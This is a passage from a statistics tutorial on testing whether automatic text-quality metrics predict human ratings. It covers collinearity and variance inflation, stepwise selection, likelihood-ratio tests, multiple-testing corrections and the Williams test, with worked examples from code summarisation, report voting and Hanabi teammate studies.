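| 600 | 0.082 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 3.4 | 0.0008 |
| 20,000 | 0.014 | 6.7 | about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Samples of this size are common. The datasets that Howcroft and Rieser use have about 4,000 to 41,000 ratings each, though clustering makes their effective sample sizes smaller.

The American Statistical Association's statement on p-values (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) includes the principle that a p-value measures neither the size of an effect nor its importance. With enough data even a tiny effect gets a small p-value, while a large effect can have an unimpressive one in a small sample. As with the six ratings, the corrected p-value of 0.25 for the 30 summaries leaves open whether the metric works.

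Sample size also affects tests of the model itself, as it does the Brant test. Chen and colleagues ran the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed rates across groups of cases, and it rejected their model (p < 0.001). But the model's forecasts were off by only about 5 percentage points on average, and they attribute the rejection to the sample size.

A confidence interval avoids much of this confusion. With 20,000 independent ratings, the interval for the weak metric's odds ratio runs from 1.07 to 1.13, so the researcher can be confident that the metric is related to the ratings, but too weakly to be of much use for choosing between texts.

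## Putting several metrics in one model

A metric that predicts ratings weakly on its own might still improve predictions when combined with others, so researchers often put several into one regression. Each odds ratio then has a narrower meaning. In a model with both BLEU and ROUGE, the odds ratio for BLEU compares texts that differ in BLEU but have the same ROUGE score.

Putting several metrics in one model can change what a metric's coefficient measures. Suppose two summaries each share 12 words with a 20-word reference, so both have a ROUGE-1 recall of 60%. One summary is 20 words long and the other 30, so their BLEU-1 scores, the share of their own words that match, are 60% and 40%. Among texts with the same reference and the same recall, a higher BLEU-1 score means a shorter text. In a model with both metrics, the BLEU-1 coefficient therefore mostly reflects whether raters like short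 texts, and it can be negative even if each metric predicts good ratings on its own.

For two metrics A and B, both measured in standard deviations, a simple formula links the slopes. If the slopes are m(A) and m(B) when each metric is fitted alone, and the metrics have a correlation of r, the slope of B in the joint model is

b(B) = (m(B) − r × m(A)) / (1 − r²)

The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression. Suppose metrics A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and, when fitted separately, slopes of 0.70 and 0.60 (odds ratios of 2.01 and 1.82). In the joint model, A's slope rises to 0.84 and B's falls to −0.16 (odds ratios of 2.32 and 0.85). Both metrics are good predictors, and no sampling error is involved. B's slope turns negative because B is slightly worse than A and nearly everything useful in B is also in A.

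### Why metrics resemble one another

A correlation of 0.9 between two metrics is plausible. Most metrics compare the same text with the same reference, so a poor reference distorts all their scores, and many count some of the same words.

Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, measured how similar automatic metrics are to each other and to human criteria on nine datasets from dialogue, image description, summarisation and translation. For each input, they ranked the competing systems by each metric and by each human criterion, such as readability or faithfulness, and computed the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in opposite orders. This share is 0 for identical rankings and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.20 for two automatic metrics, 0.16 for two human criteria, and 0.35 for an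 automatic metric and a human criterion.

Newer neural metrics ranked systems much as BLEU and ROUGE did. This is partly because the selection of metrics included five variants of ROUGE and, for translation, only versions of three related metrics. The selection also predates the use of language models as judges. Colombo and colleagues were surprised that the human criteria agreed so closely, because researchers design them to capture different qualities. They attribute the agreement to good systems tending to be good at everything. Raters who score several criteria at once may also let one overall impression influence all the scores.

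### Variance inflation

Resemblance also makes the estimates less precise. With one metric, the standard error of the slope depends on how widely the scores spread around their average. With several metrics, it depends on how widely the scores spread around the values that the other metrics would predict. If the other metrics explain a share R² of the variation in a metric, only 1 − R² of that variation is left to estimate its slope. The variance of the slope therefore grows by the variance inflation factor,

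VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

and the standard error grows by its square root. To find R², the analyst fits a linear regression that predicts the metric from all the others. (In a logistic model the exact calculation also weights each rating by p(1 − p), which most software leaves out of the VIF.)

The table shows how this affects a metric with an odds ratio of 1.5 per standard deviation, estimated from 600 independent ratings in a model with one other metric.

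| Correlation with the other metric | VIF | Standard error of the slope | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.082 | 1.28 to 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.094 | 1.25 to 1.80 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.136 | 1.15 to 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.187 | 1.04 to 2.17 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.261 | 0.90 to 2.50 |

When intervals are wide, a coefficient can have the wrong sign by chance. If a metric's true odds ratio in the joint model were 1.22, its estimate would fall below 1 in about 1% of such studies when the two metrics are uncorrelated, 14% when their correlation is 0.9, and 22% when it is 0.95.

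By convention, a VIF above 5 deserves attention and one above 10 is a problem. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both thresholds and the VIF of each predictor in a model of which of two arguments people find more convincing. The predictors are 15 scores for rhetorical qualities, such as evidence or politeness. The median VIF is 3.4, but it is 14.1 for logic and cohesion, 22.6 for sentiment and 27.4 for style. The standard error for style is therefore about five times as large as it would be if style were unrelated to the other scores. Gong and colleagues attribute this partly to length, which is one component of style, because longer arguments contain more of everything the other scores count.

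### SIDE and the ratings of code summaries

A full example of such a model comes from research on code summaries, which are short descriptions of what a piece of code does. Programmers often omit these summaries or let them go out of date, so researchers build systems that write them. They usually evaluate these systems by comparing each generated summary with the original programmer's comment, which may itself be poor.

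Mastropaolo, Di Penta and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques*, proposed SIDE, a metric that compares a summary with the code and ignores the programmer's comment. They trained a neural network on about 165,000 Java methods (short units of code). Training moved the network's representation of each method closer to that of its own summary and further from that of an unsuitable one. Some unsuitable summaries came from other methods, and others were comments that describe only a small part of the same method. The SIDE score is the cosine similarity between the representations of the code and the summary.

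To test whether SIDE captures something that other metrics miss, Mastropaolo and colleagues used ratings that Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova published in 2021. In that study, 226 researchers and practitioners rated summaries of Java methods from 0 to 5 for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency, and gave an overall score out of 100. Each method came with the programmer's summary and five machine-written ones. Mastropaolo and colleagues dropped the ratings of the programmers' summaries, which left 5,201 of the 6,253 ratings.

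They started with 40 metrics. To remove redundant ones, software repeatedly dropped the metric that the others predicted best, until the others explained no more than 80% of the variation in any remaining metric. An R² of 0.8 corresponds to a VIF of 5, so the standard errors in the final model could still be up to 2.2 times as large as with unrelated metrics. Ten metrics remained. Seven compare the summary with the programmer's comment, and three compare it with the code: SIDE, a similarity score from the language model CodeT5+, and c_coeff, the percentage of words in the summary that also occur in the code, allowing a one-letter difference.

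They then rescaled each metric to the range of the ratings and fitted a proportional odds model for each of the four ratings. A one-unit step is a fifth of the metric's range for the three 0-to-5 ratings but only about a hundredth for the overall score, so the odds ratios for the overall score are much closer to 1. The table gives the odds ratios, with p-values in brackets, corrected for testing ten metrics.

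| Metric | Content adequacy | Conciseness | Fluency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDE | 1.63 (<0.001) | 1.38 (<0.001) | 1.28 (<0.001) | 1.021 (<0.001) |
| c_coeff | 1.37 (<0.001) | 1.24 (<0.001) | 1.17 (<0.001) | 1.014 (<0.001) |
| CodeT5+ similarity | 1.14 (<0.001) | 1.06 (0.17) | 1.02 (0.54) | 1.004 (0.022) |
| SentenceBERT | 1.11 (0.023) | 1.06 (0.26) | 1.00 (0.92) | 1.006 (0.010) |
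| ROUGE-1 precision | 1.09 (0.026) | 1.01 (0.88) | 1.03 (0.46) | 1.006 (0.003) |
| BERTScore recall | 1.05 (0.39) | 1.02 (0.88) | 1.06 (0.46) | 1.003 (0.29) |
| ROUGE-W recall | 1.04 (0.37) | 1.10 (0.027) | 0.97 (0.46) | 1.000 (0.80) |
| InferSent | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.01 (0.88) | 1.05 (0.46) | 0.998 (0.53) |
| ROUGE-4 recall | 0.99 (0.78) | 0.99 (0.88) | 1.03 (0.46) | 1.002 (0.047) |
| BLEU-1 | 0.97 (0.42) | 1.07 (0.16) | 1.07 (0.23) | 0.999 (0.62) |

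SIDE has the largest odds ratio for every rating. If two summaries differ by a fifth of the SIDE range and have the same scores on the other nine metrics, the one with the higher SIDE score has 1.63 times the odds of being rated above any given level of adequacy. For the overall score, the odds ratio of 1.021 per point is equivalent to about 1.5 per fifth of the range, so SIDE predicts that score about as well as it predicts the others.

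SIDE's lead over c_coeff is smaller than it looks from the odds ratios. Rescaling by the range makes an odds ratio depend on the lowest and highest scores in the data, whereas the z-value (slope divided by standard error) doesn't change with the scale. For content adequacy, z is 13.3 for SIDE and 12.4 for c_coeff, and for the overall score it is 11.7 and 11.5. So c_coeff, which counts shared words, is nearly as informative here as SIDE, a trained neural network, and both carry information that the seven reference-based metrics lack.

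BLEU-1 and BERTScore may still be related to the ratings despite their weak results in the model. In the same data, a version of BLEU on its own has a correlation of 0.27 with content adequacy. The model includes seven metrics that all measure resemblance to the programmer's comment, so the predictive value of that resemblance is split among them, and which one comes out significant depends partly on chance. Testing all seven together would show more clearly whether resemblance to the comment helps predict the ratings.

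### How many summaries, and how many raters

The 5,201 ratings are not independent, and the regression has no terms for raters, methods or summaries, so its standard errors are probably too small. The size of this error depends mainly on how many different summaries people rated, which Mastropaolo and colleagues don't state. They write that participants assessed 36 summaries of six methods, but not whether everyone saw the same six methods.

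If all participants saw the same methods, there were only 30 different machine-written summaries, with about 173 ratings each. With a correlation of 0.3 between two people's ratings of the same summary, the design effect would be about 53, and the z-value for SIDE would fall from 13.3 to 1.8. If most participants saw different methods, so that each summary had perhaps three ratings, the same correlation would give a design effect of 1.6 and a z-value of 10.5.

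The second case is much more likely. Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025), in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, used the same ratings and averaged them where a summary had several. They found that the Spearman correlation with the overall score was 0.38 for SIDE and 0.28 for BLEU, and a permutation test of the difference gave p = 0.0002. With 30 summaries, a gap of 0.10 would be well within chance, so the data must contain far more summaries than that.

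Each rater still gave about 23 ratings, and each method still appears with five machine-written summaries, so the true standard errors may be larger than the estimated ones. SIDE and c_coeff would remain significant at the 5% level for all four ratings even if the true standard errors were three times as large. None of the seven reference-based metrics would be significant for any rating if they were 1.7 times as large. The finding that metrics based on the code add information therefore looks solid, but the smaller differences among the other metrics do not.

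### Later results for the same metrics

SIDE works less well outside Java. On content adequacy ratings that Robinson and Kummerfeld took from another study, its correlation with human scores was 0.26 for Java and 0.10 for Python. Afrin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, warn against using the Java version on other languages. Their group, which includes two of SIDE's developers, retrained the metric on Python and repeated the regression. The retrained metric had an odds ratio of 1.98, with a standard error of 0.17 for the slope.

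They also report that the average SIDE score on a set of Python summaries rose from 0.65 to 0.90 after retraining, and describe this as better alignment with human judgment. The regression is better evidence of alignment, because a higher average doesn't show it. Adding 0.25 to every score would raise the average just as much and leave the odds ratio and every correlation unchanged.

Newer metrics outperform SIDE on the ratings that Mastropaolo and colleagues used. Robinson and Kummerfeld got a correlation of 0.43 from a recent embedding model and 0.47 by asking the language model Claude 3 Opus for a grade. However, the order of the metrics depends on what the raters were asked to judge. SIDE did worst, at 0.32, on a dataset in which people rated how similar a summary was to the programmer's comment, which is unsurprising because SIDE does not use the comment. It did best, at 0.45, on a small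 set of informativeness ratings.

Other comparisons disagree on how well language models judge code summaries. In *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025), SIDE's correlations with human scores were 0.24 to 0.28, lower than those of a judge that combines several language-model grades. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), however, conventional metrics beat language-model judges, whose correlations rarely reached 0.3 and were sometimes negative. The paper suggests this happened because the judges didn't penalise the many summaries that explained the code step by step instead of stating its purpose.

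Practice has changed slowly. Robinson and Kummerfeld checked ten papers from 2024 and found that six evaluated code summaries only with word-overlap metrics. *Context Matters* (2026) still uses such metrics but adds a language-model judge, partly because word overlap may favour wordy summaries.

### Nine features, separately and together

Mastropaolo and colleagues fitted only a joint model. In their study of votes on data analysis reports, Sun and colleagues fitted each of nine features separately and then all nine together, so their results show how each estimate changes when the other features are included. As before, the odds ratios are per standard deviation of the difference between two reports and adjust for the competing language models. The last column, calculated from the published intervals, shows how many times wider each interval is on the log scale in the joint model than in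 the separate model.

| Feature | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with the other eight | Interval wider by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 1.83 (1.56 to 2.17) | 1.59 (1.29 to 1.99) | 1.3 |
| Figures | 1.51 (1.29 to 1.83) | 1.68 (1.36 to 2.14) | 1.3 |
| Tables | 1.68 (1.46 to 1.96) | 1.58 (1.34 to 1.91) | 1.2 |
| Files | 1.48 (1.25 to 1.82) | 1.24 (1.01 to 1.57) | 1.2 |
| Tool calls | 1.48 (1.29 to 1.72) | 1.08 (0.74 to 1.55) | 2.6 |
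| Model turns | 1.51 (1.31 to 1.75) | 0.99 (0.67 to 1.48) | 2.7 |
| Tokens | 1.56 (1.32 to 1.87) | 0.94 (0.66 to 1.32) | 2.0 |
| Words | 1.28 (1.11 to 1.52) | 0.81 (0.52 to 1.26) | 2.8 |
| Pages | 1.31 (1.14 to 1.55) | 0.73 (0.45 to 1.14) | 3.0 |

All nine features predict a win when fitted alone, but only four have odds-ratio intervals entirely above 1 in the joint model. Sun and colleagues conclude that the preference for more turns or longer prose is "largely absorbed by correlated output features". The odds ratio of 0.99 for turns fits this reading. However, the five features that lost significance also had their intervals become at least twice as wide. The interval for turns runs from a 33% decrease in the odds of a win to a 48% increase, because analyses with more turns almost always have more tool calls too, and the model can't separate their effects. Dropping both features and measuring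 how much worse the model fits would be a fairer test of whether they matter together.

The odds ratio for pages falls from 1.31 to 0.73 in the joint model, which compares reports with equal numbers of words, figures and tables. Among such reports, extra pages can mean little more than white space or larger pictures, so the drop doesn't show that voters dislike long reports. The interval around 0.73 also includes 1, so even a dislike of white space is uncertain.

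Adding predictors can also strengthen an association. The report with more pages won only 50.4% of the votes, yet page count has an odds ratio of 1.31 once the regression accounts for which language models wrote the two reports. Presumably some weaker models write long reports, which hides a preference for longer reports when the models are comparable.

The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples the 2,038 votes rather than the 779 people who cast them. This probably makes the intervals only slightly too narrow, since people cast 2.6 votes on average, but the average doesn't show how often the most active users voted. A design effect of 1.3 would widen the intervals by 14%. The lower limit for files would then fall from 1.01 to 0.98, while the intervals for running time, figures and tables would still exclude 1. The result for running time comes only from completed comparisons. Some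 users stopped the slower analysis before it finished, so the votes underrepresent people who dislike waiting.

### How stepwise removal manufactures significance

When most metrics in a model are not significant, many analysts use backward stepwise selection, in which they drop the metric with the largest p-value, refit the model, and repeat until every remaining metric is significant. Mastropaolo and colleagues instead removed redundant metrics by looking only at the metrics, not the ratings.

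Wołk and Koržinek (2016), in *Comparison and Adaptation of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Quality Assessment of Re-Speaking*, report every step of such a selection. In re-speaking, a trained person repeats what a live speaker says, and software turns the clearer speech into subtitles. They wanted an automatic substitute for the NER score, which people compute by finding and weighting errors in the subtitles. They used linear regression on 57 transcripts, with seven metrics as predictors, most of them from machine translation. The table shows what happens to BLEU across the five models. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in NER scores that a model explains, corrected for the number of predictors.

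| Model | Coefficient of BLEU | Standard error | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven metrics | 0.176 | 0.122 | 0.157 | 0.759 |
| TER removed | 0.189 | 0.117 | 0.113 | 0.763 |
| RIBES also removed | 0.184 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.766 |
| METEOR-PL also removed | 0.285 | 0.096 | 0.005 | 0.760 |
| METEOR also removed | 0.254 | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.761 |

BLEU became significant when the procedure removed METEOR-PL, a Polish version of the metric METEOR. Before that step, the p-values were 0.119 for BLEU and 0.133 for METEOR-PL. The procedure dropped METEOR-PL because its p-value was slightly larger, and BLEU then accounted for much of what METEOR-PL had predicted. A few different transcripts could have reversed the choice. Adjusted R² hardly changed between steps, so there was no reason in the data to prefer one model to another.

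Wołk and Koržinek conclude that BLEU is the most significant predictor of the human score, but they caution that the sample is very small. The p-value of 0.006 is valid only if these three metrics were chosen before anyone saw the data. In the first model, fitted before any selection, the p-value was 0.157.

The final equation is

NER = 86.55 + 0.254 × BLEU + 0.924 × NIST − 0.221 × EBLEU

EBLEU is the paper's own extension of BLEU, which gives credit for synonyms and rare words. Its coefficient is negative (p = 0.001), even though better subtitles have higher EBLEU scores. The five transcripts with the highest EBLEU have an average NER score of 95.9, and the five with the lowest have 89.7. The coefficient is negative because BLEU and EBLEU are nearly the same measure, not because lowering EBLEU would improve the subtitles. The published standard errors imply a variance inflation factor of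 about 125 for BLEU in the first model and still about 70 in the last. The two scores usually rise together, and if both rise by 10 points, the predicted NER score rises by only 0.33.

Stepwise selection can also keep metrics that have no relation to the ratings. If ten metrics are unrelated to the ratings and to each other, at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance in about 40% of studies (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Backward selection removes the others, so the published table shows only the metrics that remain. An analyst who needs a short list of metrics can avoid this by choosing it with half of the texts and computing the p-values from the other half.

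### Asking whether a metric adds anything

A better approach is to decide in advance which metrics are already in use and test what a new one adds to them. The likelihood-ratio test does this by comparing two nested models, meaning the larger model contains every predictor in the smaller one.

The test can also assess several metrics together, whereas each p-value in a regression table covers only one. The chi-squared distribution then has one degree of freedom per added metric. Suppose two metrics with a correlation of 0.95 each have a slope of 0.2 in a joint model of 600 independent ratings. Each has a standard error of 0.26 and a p-value of 0.44, so a reader of the table would dismiss both. But removing both gives a test statistic of about 23 with two degrees of freedom, and a p-value of about 0.00001. At least one of the two is clearly related to the ratings, although the data can't be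 used to tell which, and a researcher can keep either one with almost no loss of fit.

If texts and raters repeat, both models should be mixed models with the same random effects. Even then, a significant result doesn't show that the new metric is worth computing.

Held-out log loss measures the size of the improvement. The analyst fits both models to part of the data and uses them to predict the remaining verdicts. The loss for each verdict is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that verdict. If the model predicted a 65% chance of acceptance, the loss is 0.43 if the rater accepts and 1.05 if the rater rejects. A model that always predicts 50% has an average loss of 0.69. The metric improves prediction if the model that includes it has a lower average loss on the held-out verdicts.

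The analyst should use held-out data to judge whether extra metrics help, because they always improve the fit to the data used for fitting, even if they are useless. Each useless metric raises the log-likelihood on the fitting data by about 0.5 on average and lowers it by about as much on new data of the same size. With 600 ratings, ten useless metrics seem to reduce the average loss per rating by 0.008 but actually increase it by 0.008. A metric with an odds ratio of 1.5 per standard deviation reduces the loss by about 0.02 when people accept about half the texts, so the ten useless ones would cancel two-fifths of its benefit. The analyst should hold out whole texts, with all their ratings, because otherwise a model with many metrics can partly learn which texts people liked and seem to predict better than it would on new ones.

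Gong and colleagues ran a similar check by removing each rhetorical quality in turn and testing the refitted model on held-out pairs of arguments. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Removing logic and cohesion, which had a VIF of 14.1, changed the AUC from 0.8580 to 0.8585. Removing style, which had the highest VIF, lowered it to 0.8299, and removing text length alone lowered it by the same amount. The VIFs come from a model with 15 scores, while the removal tests used a model with the 55 components of those scores. A high VIF shows that a coefficient is uncertain, but not that the model can do without the predictor. The smallest differences in AUC mean little, because the reported accuracies imply a test set of 400 pairs, for which the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.02.

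Colombo and colleagues trained a flexible model (gradient-boosted decision trees) to predict human scores from all the automatic metrics together and tested it on held-out data. Kendall's tau between the predictions and the human scores rarely exceeded 0.4. When they repeated this with only the metrics that existed at each point in time, the predictions improved little over the years. Human scores on the other criteria predicted a given human score much better than the metrics did, and adding the metrics to them hardly helped.

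They recommend that developers aim for metrics that agree with people but differ from existing metrics. Even a random number generator ranks systems differently from existing metrics, so a new metric also has to improve the predictions of a model that already contains the old ones. SIDE passed such a test against the metrics of 2023. Robinson and Kummerfeld correlated each metric with the ratings separately, so the higher correlation they found for a language model's grade doesn't show whether adding SIDE to the grade would improve predictions. Fitting two nested models to the same ratings, one with the grade alone and one with both, would show whether it does.

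## Testing many metrics on the same ratings

Fitting a separate regression for each metric avoids collinearity but produces many p-values. A study that tests ten metrics against three rating aspects, such as fluency, coherence and accuracy, produces 30 p-values. If no metric were related to any rating, each test would still have a 5% chance of a significant result, so the study would produce 1.5 false positives on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, if the tests are independent.

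Tests on the same ratings are usually not independent. If the raters happen to like several texts that BLEU scores highly, ROUGE probably scores those texts highly too, so the same coincidence raises both test statistics. When neither metric is related to the ratings, the correlation between their test statistics is about the same as the correlation between their scores. If the two metrics are tested on different aspects of quality, the correlation between the test statistics is about the correlation between the metrics multiplied by the correlation between the aspects. For example, if the metrics correlate at 0.8 and the aspects at 0.7, the test statistics correlate at about 0.56.

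The expected number of false positives is still 1.5, but they tend to occur together. The table assumes that every pair of the 30 test statistics has the same correlation.

| Correlation between tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 5.9 |

Six significant results from six similar metrics can therefore come from one accident in the ratings.

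### Four corrections on one list

The table below gives invented p-values for ten metrics, each tested alone against the same ratings. Eight are under 0.05. The other columns give each metric's threshold under four common procedures.

| Metric | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| B | 0.0031 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
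| C | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| D | 0.0075 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| E | 0.0084 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| F | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
| G | 0.0310 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
| H | 0.0460 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 |
| I | 0.2100 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 |
| J | 0.6400 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |
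| Significant | A–H | A–B | A–C | A–G | A–E |

Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm starts from the smallest p-value and divides 0.05 by the number of tests still to be made, so the thresholds are 0.05/10, 0.05/9, 0.05/8 and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, here metric D's. Both procedures limit the probability of even one false positive to 5%, however the tests depend on each other. Holm never finds fewer significant metrics than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that readers can check it in their heads.

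The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The threshold for the k-th smallest p-value is 0.05 × k/10. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is under its own threshold, here G's, and declares G and every metric with a smaller p-value significant. The 5% is an average over many studies, so the share of false positives among these seven metrics can differ from 5%.

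The proof behind Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Similar metrics on the same ratings come close to meeting these conditions, but the proof does not cover every set of correlated two-sided tests. Benjamini–Yekutieli is valid under any dependence, but for ten tests it divides every Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 2.93. Metrics C and D miss their own thresholds but still count as significant because E passes its own.

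All four procedures require deciding which tests to correct together. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared every pair of summary metrics and applied Bonferroni separately to each metric's comparisons with the others. In an appendix they grouped the tests by dataset instead. In the study of code summaries, Mastropaolo and colleagues corrected for the ten metrics but not for the four ratings they modelled. Also applying Bonferroni across the four ratings would raise the p-value for ROUGE-W and conciseness from 0.027 to 0.11, while SIDE would stay significant throughout.

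The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the metrics are similar. An analyst can instead find the threshold by shuffling the human ratings among the texts, keeping each text's ratings together, then rerunning all 30 tests and recording the smallest p-value. After a few thousand shuffles, the threshold is the value that 5% of these smallest p-values fall below. It is close to 0.0017 for unrelated metrics and rises towards 0.05 as the metrics become more alike.

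These procedures also assume that each p-value is correct on its own. In the earlier design with 20 raters for each of 30 summaries, the ordinary standard errors were 2.59 times too small. With those standard errors, about seven of 30 useless metrics would be significant even at the Bonferroni threshold.

### The case against correcting

Correction for multiple testing protects against declaring a relation where the true slope is exactly zero, which is rarely the case for metrics. *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014) points out that nearly any document-level metric correlates with human judgment significantly above zero. If most metrics have some relation to the ratings, a stricter threshold mainly makes the researcher miss real relations.

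A Bonferroni correction exaggerates the slopes that remain significant. Suppose a metric has a true slope of 0.2 per standard deviation and a standard error of 0.1. At the 5% level, the study detects it 52% of the time, and the significant estimates average 0.28. With a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests, the study detects it 13% of the time, and the significant estimates average 0.36, nearly twice the true slope. Gelman (2017) argues more generally, in *The Failure of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing When Studying Incremental Changes*, that selecting results by significance does not work when measurements are noisy and effects are small.

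One alternative is to report every estimate and shrink it. A multilevel model treats the ten slopes as draws from a common distribution and pulls each one towards the average:

shrunken slope = m + w(b − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here b is a metric's own estimate, m is the average slope, and τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes. If m is 0.3 and both τ and the standard error are 0.1, then w is 0.5. An estimate of 0.6 becomes 0.45 and an estimate of 0.1 becomes 0.2. The highest estimate is lowered the most, which is appropriate because some of its lead is probably due to luck. In practice τ has to be estimated from the data. Because estimates on shared ratings have correlated errors, the model has to include their correlations as well as their standard errors.

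Shrinkage also has a weakness, because it treats the metrics as one group. If that group contained nine word-overlap scores and a language model's grade that really is better, the nine scores would pull down the estimate for the grade. Shrinking within each family of metrics reduces the problem, but the analyst has to choose the families.

Another option is to name one hypothesis in advance, for example that a new metric predicts overall quality better than BERTScore does. That test needs no correction for multiple testing, even if the paper reports many other metrics as background. This works only if the researchers fixed the metric, its settings and the rating aspect before seeing the results.

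Both arguments are persuasive for a study of ten familiar metrics but weaker for a search through a large collection. If someone tested all 283 metrics in the inventory that *AutoMetrics* cites and none of them were related to the ratings, about 14 would still be significant at the 0.05 level. A correction is an easy way to keep them off the list.

### One regression per metric in Hanabi

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, looked for measurements of a game-playing program that predict how much people like having it as a teammate. They used Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate to stack cards in order but cannot see their own cards and may give each other only a few hints. Each of 241 people played with two of eight programs and rated both. The outcome was the sum of six answers about teamwork.

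Siu and colleagues tested eleven metrics, including the score a program gets when it plays with a copy of itself and the diversity of its moves. The metrics were so strongly correlated that a regression with all of them was unstable. Siu and colleagues decided against dropping metrics by their variance inflation factors because this would have removed some of the properties they wanted to study. They also rejected ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, because they had no good basis for choosing the penalty. Instead, they fitted a separate linear regression for each metric (a parabola for one of them) and set the Bonferroni-corrected significance threshold at 0.05/18, or 0.0028.

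The correction didn't change any verdicts, which would be the same at a threshold of 0.05. The table of results has 19 p-values, so the divisor is off by one, but this doesn't matter either because every p-value is at most 0.001 or at least 0.06.

Whether to include a program that plays at random mattered much more. Siu and colleagues report the correlations with the teamwork rating both ways.

| Metric | With the random program | Without it |
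|---|---|---|
| Score in the games with people | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Score when playing with a copy of itself | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Diversity of moves | −0.086 | 0.301 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.332 | 0.058 |

In the last row, programs that blunder more tend to get better ratings, mostly because the random program loses so quickly that it seldom has the chance to make this mistake. Without that program, the correlation nearly vanishes. After removing another program with short games as well, the correlation is −0.155 (p = 0.003), roughly at the Bonferroni threshold.

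A larger problem is that most of the metrics have a single value per program. The published p-values imply that the regressions treated all 482 ratings as independent, although those ratings cover only eight programs. Without the random program, about 410 ratings of seven programs remain. If two ratings of the same program had a correlation of just 0.05 beyond what the metric explains, the p-value for diversity of moves would rise from below 0.001 to about 0.02, which is not significant after the correction for the number of metrics. That correction does not account for correlation between ratings of the same program.

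### When one metric is significant and another is not

If one metric has a significant slope and another doesn't, that doesn't show that the first works and the second doesn't, or that the first is better. Suppose metric A has a slope of 0.5 and metric B has a slope of 0.3, both with a standard error of 0.2. The p-values are 0.01 and 0.13. If the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.2 has a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 and a p-value of 0.48.

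Gelman and Stern (2006) described this error and stressed that the problem is not only that cutoffs are arbitrary, because even large changes in significance can correspond to small, non-significant changes in the underlying quantities. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an example in which two identical experiments yield p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, but their estimates differ by only 1.1 times the standard error of the difference.

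For two metrics on the same ratings, the estimates are not independent, and the standard error of the difference is

√(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B))

where ρ is the correlation between the two slope estimates. If ρ is 0.5, the p-value for A against B is 0.32. If ρ is 0.9, which is plausible for two similar metrics, it is 0.025. So the separate p-values can mislead in both directions, and the same goes for looking at whether two confidence intervals overlap.

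### Testing the difference

For correlations, the standard tool in machine translation is the Williams test, which Graham and Baldwin introduced to the field. It needs three correlations, namely each metric with the human ratings, r(A) and r(B), and the two metrics with each other, r(AB). With n texts, the test statistic is

t = (r(A) − r(B)) × √[(n − 1)(1 + r(AB)) / D]

D = 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r(A) + r(B))²(1 − r(AB))³

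K = 1 − r(AB)² − r(A)² − r(B)² + 2 × r(AB) × r(A) × r(B)

and it follows a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom if the two true correlations are equal.

*A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) gives the example of two metrics that correlate at 0.70 and 0.72 with 500 human judgments. Each correlation is highly significant on its own, but that doesn't show whether one metric is better than the other. The Williams test checks whether the difference between the two correlations is significant.

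| Correlation between the two metrics | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 1.46 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.98 | 3.2 | 0.001 |

Similar metrics make errors on the same texts, so most of the sampling error cancels when one metric's correlation with the human ratings is subtracted from the other's. A metric that resembles many other metrics therefore gets more statistically significant wins than an equally good metric that doesn't, which is why Graham and Baldwin warn against ranking metrics by their number of wins.

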